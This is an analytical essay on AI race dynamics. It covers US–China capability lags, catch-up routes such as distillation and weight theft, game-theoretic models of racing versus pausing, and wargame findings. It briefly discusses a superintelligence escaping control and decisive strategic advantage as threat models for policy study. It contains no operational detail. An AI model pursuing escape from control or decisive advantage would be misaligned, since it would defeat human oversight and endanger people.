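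The research loop could raise the exponent even without becoming self-sustaining. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1 per cent improvement in software currently leads to about 0.56 per cent more research effort (9 per cent a point, compounded, times the 6.5 points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of software or compute). Some of that extra effort improves the software again, which adds more effort, and so on. With ρ at 1, the loop makes the long-run effect of outside investment 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as strong. Doubling outside investment would then eventually make software nearly five times as efficient, compared with twice as efficient without the loop. This assumes that engineers have become four times as productive. If they have become only twice as productive, software would become about 2.6 times as efficient. Both results count as increasing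 returns, though they could take years to appear.

A research loop can also turn a small difference in effort into a large difference in capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, but that AI makes research ten times as productive between the automation of coding and the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If two companies have equal chips, and one puts half of its compute into research while the other puts in a quarter, the first reaches that point in 18 months and the second in 22. Gan's equations imply that the second company is only 44 per cent of the way there when the first finishes. It would have been 71 per cent of the way there if AI had not been speeding up the research. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the size of its effect.

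Ord also concludes that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

This requires the leader to keep its discoveries to itself. If a new training method reaches every competitor within weeks, the research loop speeds up the whole industry and an extra dollar of research buys little advantage over anyone. Secrecy would make the loop decisive, but it would also discourage followers, who in most models of races give up or slow down once they have no prospect of catching up. Competition would then be fiercest before the loop became strong, while several companies or states still thought they could get ahead.

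## How long a lead in AI lasts

The value of leading in AI depends on the lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader has achieved. Suppose the best model earns its owner an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it. Winning is then worth $6 billion more than losing if the lag is six months, and $36 billion more if it is three years. In a Tullock contest between two companies with k = 1, each would spend $1.5 billion in the first case and $9 billion in the second.

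A government that hopes for a decisive advantage needs its lead to last until it has disarmed its rivals or gained power over them some other way. If that takes eight months, a ten-month lead might be enough, but a six-month lead would give only a temporary advantage. A few months' difference in how far rivals lag behind could therefore determine whether a decisive advantage is possible.

### The measured lag

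American developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed that frontier by an average of 7 months, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average from January to May 2026. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch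 AI calculates for the frontier since September 2024.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading American models when it came out in April 2026. CAISI gives models the same questions and uses their results to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It then looks for the earlier American model with the same ability, which for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5. GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. It would solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

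By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was only two months. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and a test on which every good model scores close to the maximum cannot show how far apart they are. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

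A model can therefore score only slightly below the leader and still be many months behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described as near parity.

It is unclear from later Chinese models whether the lag is growing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, to be level with an American one from six months earlier. In cyber attack and defence, the lag was only four months. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported that Z.ai's next model had beaten Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks. But in November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Most of these estimates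 fall between four and nine months. A follower that close will probably stay in the race, since in most theoretical models of races followers give up only when the gap is wide.

American companies' leads over each other are even shorter. Arbel and Tokson observe that the companies change places on the leaderboards every month, and that AI products have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its customers. A company can therefore expect a much shorter monopoly than the United States could.

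### What the lag leaves out

These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. If a leader finishes its models three months before releasing them, and the follower waits only one month, an eight-month lag between releases is a ten-month lag in capability. A leader may also keep its best model from most customers. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 and GPT-5.5 a score of 41. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with publicly available models would have shown little more than half of the gap.

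The lag also doesn't measure how much work each country can get from its models. On Segal's figures, the United States had five times China's computing power in May 2025. If China matched the best American model, it could run only about a fifth as many copies and get about a fifth as much research or hacking out of them. Cheaper models make up for some of this. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests. It cost up to 53 per cent less, but on one test it cost 41 per cent more.

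### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a rival to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies have become more secretive since then, but rivals can still learn from a product even if its maker explains nothing. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked and was worth investing in. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

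Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who move between countries have mostly gone to the leader. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. If more Chinese-trained researchers stayed in China or returned, the country's lag could shrink even without theft.

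A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because any model trained on the web will have seen some text that ChatGPT wrote.

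Sources disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The British and American testing institutes found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation, presumably because a model that learns from another's answers picks up only the skills those answers display. But Interconnects says that how Chinese developers keep pace is "really not a distillation story". The crackdown on distillation that Ahmed describes should help settle the question, because if distillation matters a lot, the lag will grow as American companies get better at blocking it.

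Even successful distillation leaves the follower behind, because it cannot start until the leader lets people use the model. A thief who steals the weights, however, gets the whole model at once, possibly before its release. A model with 750 billion parameters, about the size of GLM-5.3, takes up 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which could be copied in 17 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because private companies keep them in data centres connected to networks. They know of at least one theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and suspect that others went unnoticed. But a thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and cannot learn from the weights how to build the next one.

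Finally, developers give models away. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how R1 had been made. As long as Chinese companies publish their best weights, any government with enough chips can have a model four to six months behind the best closed ones, even if it could never build one itself. This would make an American monopoly harder to maintain. Chinese companies could stop publishing, though, and would have a strong reason to if they took the lead.

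### What slows them down

The main barrier is the supply of chips, which the United States restricts through export controls. A shortage of chips could by itself explain a lag of the size observed. Suppose Chinese developers had all the same software as American ones, at the same time, but only a fifth of the computing power. The compute used for training has grown about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so the two together grow 13.5-fold a year. The time needed to make up a fivefold shortfall is

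ln 5 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.62 years

or about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. If the American advantage in chips fell to twofold, the lag would be about three months, and if it rose to tenfold, nearly eleven. Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China should therefore shorten the American lead.

The close match is partly luck, because a country's share of the world's chips is not its share of the compute in any particular training run. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest that some Chinese developers need less compute than this calculation assumes. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a seventh of the training compute of GPT-5, the model CAISI found it similar to. If software efficiency triples each year, eight months of progress would only have halved the compute required. DeepSeek may have unusually good methods, or distillation may have saved it some of the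 work. The GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative, could also be wrong.

Export controls may have encouraged this efficiency. Arbel and Tokson argue that Chinese companies had to economise on compute, and that reasoning models then shifted the competition towards algorithms, where those companies could innovate and not just follow. In the long run the scarce input may be electricity, and China has been better at expanding its supply.

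A leader can also keep its methods secret, but a company that withholds its models loses sales, and rivals learn what is possible from each model it releases. Since governments do not depend on sales, a state project might keep a lead longer than a commercial one.

Some knowledge is hard to copy because it isn't written down, and engineers learn it by running a process and fixing what goes wrong. Arbel and Tokson accept that such know-how has protected decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips. Training a large model also takes know-how of this kind, but DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that it has been a fairly weak barrier so far.

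### Software and weapons

Arbel and Tokson conclude that AI will spread even faster than past weapons did. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes a similar view from Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology. Wang thinks China is behind the United States in AI, "but not by years". If an American company built superintelligence, he thinks Chinese developers would probably do so soon after. The United States might then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage immediately.

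Roggeveen replies that being first with the bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He is less sure that being second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. A short lead is worth far more to a country already fighting for its survival, because it can use the weapon at once. The United States and China are not at war, so either would have to start a war to use a short military lead in the same way.

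Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli take the opposite view of weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying the leader's research is no longer enough for latecomers to catch up, even when globalisation and hacking make copying easier. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers could catch up easily this way. In a modern fighter, a very large number of parts must work together, and they interfere with one another in ways that engineers cannot predict from the blueprints. The knowledge of how to fix these problems stays with the organisations that have done it. They contrast Germany, which quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, with China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite years of espionage.

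Their argument does not apply to a finished AI model, because a copy of its weights works exactly as well as the original. It applies better to what a country might build with AI. Most of the proposed routes to a decisive advantage depend on complicated hardware, such as robot armies, missile defences or sensors that can find submarines. A rival that stole the AI model used to design this hardware would still have to manufacture it. The leader's military advantage could therefore outlast its advantage in software by years. But the leader would have to solve the same manufacturing problems first, and the rival could be catching up in AI during that time.

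### Why the same lag can become a bigger lead

A lead of six months sounds modest because people imagine progress at its usual pace. If capability doubles every D months, a leader whose rival lags by L months is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

"Capability" here has to be something countable, such as the number of AI researchers a country can run or the output of its robot factories.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 9-month lag |
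|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |

If AI capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every two months, the same follower has 12.5 per cent.

Daniel Kokotajlo used this point in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to argue that one project could dominate the rest even if AI took years to improve. Many people had assumed that this could happen only if AI improved within days or weeks. Kokotajlo argued that an ordinary lead in months would come to represent a much larger lead in technology. If AI made all research ten times as fast, for example, the current Chinese lag of seven months would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, even if the United States did not improve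 its security or extend its head start.

### Whether catching up would speed up too

One reply is that the six-month lag would shrink, because a follower's AI could read the leader's papers, work out how its products function and break into its computers. If catching up went six times as fast, the lag would fall to one month. With capability doubling every two months, the leader would then be ahead by a factor of 1.4, the same as before. So Kokotajlo's case requires progress to speed up more than imitation does.

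Some parts of catching up would probably be hard to accelerate. Suppose a follower with a six-month lag spends two months learning what the leader did and four months obtaining chips and training its own model. If AI makes only the learning six times as fast, the lag falls to 4.3 months. With doubling every two months, the leader is then ahead by a factor of 4.5, roughly midway between the two extremes. Stealing the weights would remove most of the remaining delay, so the security of the leader's data centres is one of the most important influences on the size of its lead. The leader could use its AI, which would be better than the thief's, to help defend them.

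There is little evidence so far that followers are catching up faster. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier rose from three months to four while AI was doing a growing share of AI research. But one month is a small change, and on most countable measures progress is still much slower than a doubling every two months.

Arbel and Tokson add that a lead based on self-improving AI would last only if growth stayed exponential, and that otherwise competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They are right that competitors would eventually catch up, but the leader could use its advantage before then. Suppose two countries start out level, the leader's capability doubles every two months for 20 months before reaching a limit, and the follower goes through the same process six months later. The leader's advantage grows to eightfold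 in the first six months, stays there for 14 months, and disappears over the following six. The follower catches up completely after 26 months, unless the leader has used those 14 months to stop it.

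## Races in which a disaster would hurt every competitor

In an ordinary contest, a competitor that hurries risks only its own money. In the AI race, a company or government that skips tests may also raise the chance of a disaster that would hurt its rivals. This shared danger complicates the third premise of the argument for unusual intensity, because a larger danger gives rivals a reason to hold back even though a larger prize still makes them hurry.

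Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. By skipping a round of tests, one of them can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth 10. Skipping the tests also adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 300, an expected loss of 6 for each. The company therefore gains 4 by hurrying, while its rival loses 16. If the prize were 200, the company would gain 14. If the prize were still 100 but the disaster would cost each company 600, the company would lose 2 by hurrying, so it would run the tests.

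### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, even though both sides would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side would stop if it were sure the other would, but would rather race than stop alone. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma and illustrates it with these payoffs to one state:

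| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

If racing against a cautious rival were worth 12 instead of 2, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. At 2, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That requires very little trust, but the numbers are only illustrative. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 9, the state should hold back only if it thought its rival was at least as likely to hold back as to race.

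In a trust dilemma, an agreement to stop racing may only need a way for each side to check that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also needs penalties, because a state still wants to race even when it knows its rival has stopped.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out what separates the two cases. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that does not accelerate has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that does. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth

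(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating is more than c, the harm from the danger, and in a trust dilemma if it is less. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 20 and a trust dilemma if c is 30.

In this model, a country always does best to accelerate if its rival does, however large c is. This follows from the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds no danger. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country might prefer to stay careful even when its rival does not.

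Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose accelerating brings a country a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives (a gain of 24 minus a loss of 14). If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development is stable as long as it earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close. It is also unclear why careful development would earn more before AGI arrives, since a company that releases a better model sooner usually gains customers.

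### Capability, safety and enmity

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman with the first formal model of competitors who neglect safety in a race to superintelligence. In that model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

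A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to neglect safety. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d. The follower prefers this to losing safely if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently if s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore limits its safety to d/e. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent at full enmity and 40 per cent at half that level.

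The most surprising result concerns what teams know about capabilities. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e(n − 1). The table gives the resulting chance of a disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

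| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how strong it is has to choose one level of safety for every case. If it learns that it is weak, it can win only by being reckless, and a leader that learns a rival is close has to neglect safety to stay ahead. Knowledge therefore raises the danger compared with complete ignorance. But real AI companies know a lot about their own models, so the last two rows are the more relevant comparison. In those rows, learning about the rival either makes no difference or reduces the danger, because a team that knows it has a big lead can be careful and still win.

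Two assumptions limit what we can learn from the model. The teams choose only once, so they cannot respond if a rival slows down. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a complete enemy, which excludes governments that would rather lose to their rival than risk human extinction.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues drop the second assumption. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C in a disaster. A winner that paused causes no disaster, while a winner that raced causes one 15 per cent of the time, so its safety s is 0.85. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

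Racing also makes a state more likely to win. Its odds against a rival that pauses rise by a factor of exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ sets how much luck is involved. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, so a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time instead of 50. The table gives a state's expected payoff when W = 1, which means that losing safely is worth nothing.

| Cost of disaster, C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
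|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C = 3, each does best by doing what the other does, which is a trust dilemma. When C = 10, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

For equal rivals, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses once C reaches

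W(1 − exp(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

which is 1.59 here. It is the best reply even to a rival that races once C reaches

sW(exp(B) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

which is 8.86. Below a disaster cost of about 1.6 times the prize, then, both states race. Above about 8.9 times, both pause. In between, either can happen. If W is 0.7, perhaps because the loser would share some of the benefits, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

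Within the middle range, the trust a state needs in its rival falls sharply as C rises. With W = 1, a state should pause at C = 2 only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause. At C = 3 it needs to be 48 per cent sure, and at C = 8 only 3 per cent. An agreement might therefore become much easier to reach if both governments worried somewhat more about disaster, even if they trusted each other no more than before.

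The thresholds also depend heavily on σ. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures how much a state can improve its odds of winning by racing, and a pause is more attractive if racing achieves little. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. But in the formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it.

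"Pause" has an unusual meaning here too, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the whole prize, with no danger. The model therefore supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban. Under a real ban, neither state would get the prize, so the comparison would also depend on how much each values the world as it is.

When the rivals are unequal, the laggard can be more dangerous than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and C = 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. A laggard this far behind would often give up in an ordinary race, but here it has less reason to quit because it can gain speed by neglecting safety, which costs no money.

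When W = 1, C measures how much worse a government considers a disaster than losing to its rival. A government that considers subjugation as bad as extinction therefore has a C of 0. This is below both thresholds, so the government races despite the 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see disaster as the greater danger, citing expert warnings, polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But polls measure the fears of voters, not governments. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that his government still worries more about losing than about disaster.

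### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan studies companies instead of states and asks how much competition speeds them up. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable, over the period between the automation of coding and the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, a company that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

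Slowing down helps in this model because it gives safety research more time, but a company accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the danger enough. If a common rule set the same pace for all three companies, the required reduction would be 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period. That reduction would offset the cost of getting their profits a month later.

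A company that decides alone requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75 points, because it counts only its own third of the danger it adds. Each month of waiting also reduces its chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5 points to the required cut. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the cut required under the common rule.

| | Computing power for research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
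|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Arriving early wins nothing extra | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points over the common rule. This gap has two causes, the contest and each company's failure to count all the danger it adds, and the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points of the gap, or 91 per cent. If each company already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. The shares differ because the causes multiply each other, so a company that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize.

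The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore does not measure how strongly competition drives real AI companies. But it shows that if they were willing to go that fast despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to others' losses would not be enough to explain it.

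The contest matters less when the danger is smaller. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. If the period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, companies do not settle on putting half their computing power into research, however strong the contest is. If extra time produced no safety knowledge, even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

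If one company slows down alone, the risk falls much less than under a rule that slows all three. When one company slows to the pace that rule would set, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Companies also respond to safety requirements by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit. If each company has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, it raises its research share to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence audits safety but sets no limit on speed, and for the same reason Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

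### More competitors

In most of these models, adding competitors increases the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if nobody knows any team's capability and enmity is complete, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. In Gan's model, the chance is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 with three and 81 with four. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and others, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share of it towards speed.

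It is less certain that each company will hurry more as others join. Gan gets this result by assuming that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many companies there are, so each new company reduces the others' share of it. If every company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as their number grows. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more companies could cause a catastrophe.

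### Whether more danger brings more restraint

In Roussel's model, both sides race when the danger is low, both hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible when it is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern with very different assumptions. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed, and there is danger only while the leading AI is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research.

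A company's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Let λ be the average rate of disaster that the companies would face by racing, weighted toward the near future. Joint pacing cannot last if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing is not an equilibrium if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between these two values, both joint pacing and constant racing are possible.

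With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. They fall to 0.25 and 0.5 if safety research speeds up to three quarters of the companies' top speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because a company that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

The existence of these three ranges seems fairly robust, since it does not depend on whether the competitors are states or companies, or on whether they choose once or continually. But it does depend on restraint actually making them safer. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh first assume that the danger disappears as soon as both companies stop developing, and find that a more dangerous technology shortens the race. They then consider what happens if the AI that companies have already built stays dangerous for ever. In that case, a company stops only when further progress would raise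 its profits at a lower rate than

(growth of the danger) / (discount rate + current danger)

If the discount rate is 0.1 and the danger grows by 0.05 with each unit of progress, the company stops once progress adds less than 25 per cent to its profits when the current danger is 0.1. When the current danger is 0.4, it continues until progress adds less than 10 per cent. A higher current danger prolongs the race because a company that expects to be destroyed soon anyway has little left to protect. Warnings that disaster is already likely could therefore have the opposite of their intended effect, unless they come with a way to reduce the danger.

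### What rivals can see

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that competitors may be safer when they know less. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh mostly reach the opposite conclusion because the companies in their model can respond to what they see. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where going further would not be worth the danger even if the rival stayed where it was. The first is willing to stop because it knows the second will see this and stop too. If companies take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop would fall behind before the other noticed, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

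The outcome also depends on how strongly each company suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. Companies that trust each other very little always race to disaster, while those with a great deal of trust usually stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they can avoid disaster by stopping together at an agreed time, but better monitoring may tempt each company to keep racing until it has seen the other stop.

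In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If it takes more than 2.3 units of time on average to learn that a rival has stopped, the companies may still stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival willing to stop would follow quickly. An inspection system that shortens this time, but not to below 0.6 units, could therefore do harm.

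Hidden models cause a similar problem. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company may see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it. If that delay is a year and safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, a company that breaks an agreement can secretly gain the equivalent of six months' progress at top speed. When the danger is moderate, joint pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten it.

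Knowing that a rival is close can be a reason to neglect safety. But evidence that the rival is keeping an agreement to slow down can be a reason to slow down too, especially for a company or state that can speed up again if the rival does.

Sharing the research itself would have a larger effect on the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies usually publish after a delay and keep some findings to themselves. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out.

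### The case for racing turned against itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons to race to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They draw three conclusions from assumptions they accept for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

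The first is that racing invites war, because a nuclear-armed rival may attack the leader's data centres rather than lose its deterrent. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres that use a great deal of electricity are difficult to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. The lead also may not last if rivals can steal the leader's work, and rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

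Second, they conclude that the AI would be unusually hard to control. An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. It would also have to improve very quickly, before other countries could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop and test ways to control it.

Finally, whoever controlled the AI would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, so even winning the race could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

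Katzke and Futerman argue persuasively that a decisive advantage would make the race more dangerous. But it would also make winning more valuable and losing worse, and they do not show that the danger would grow more than the prize. In Roussel's model, when W rises from 0.7 to 1, the harm from a disaster must be at least 8.9 times the value of the prize, up from 5.9 times, for both states to pause.

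Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational despite the danger. In it, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or American subjugation. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race, because that carries the lower risk. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, it would hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on verification to make restraint possible, and they expect a superintelligence project to be distinctive enough for inspectors to find.

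### Role-played races

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the AI race, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and others described 43 sessions of the game held over four years. Races between the players often destabilised the game's world. Players also reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them in force, and the security of AI projects against theft and sabotage was often important.

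According to *The Manhattan Trap*, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and others thought a losing state would see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking, unless an earlier treaty protected its independence.

The game is useful for discovering moves that a simple model leaves out, but it is weak evidence of how often real governments would make them. The findings are patterns that the facilitators noticed, not the results of a controlled experiment. The rules make powerful AI achievable, so participants start with a belief that real leaders may not share. Participants also know that nobody will die if they start a war.

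Still, in all the formal models above, the losing side can only race, slow down or stop, and cannot attack. Adding the option to attack could make the leader more cautious, since pulling ahead would invite an attack. It could also encourage the leader to hide its progress, which in Fudenberg and Koh's models makes mutual restraint harder.

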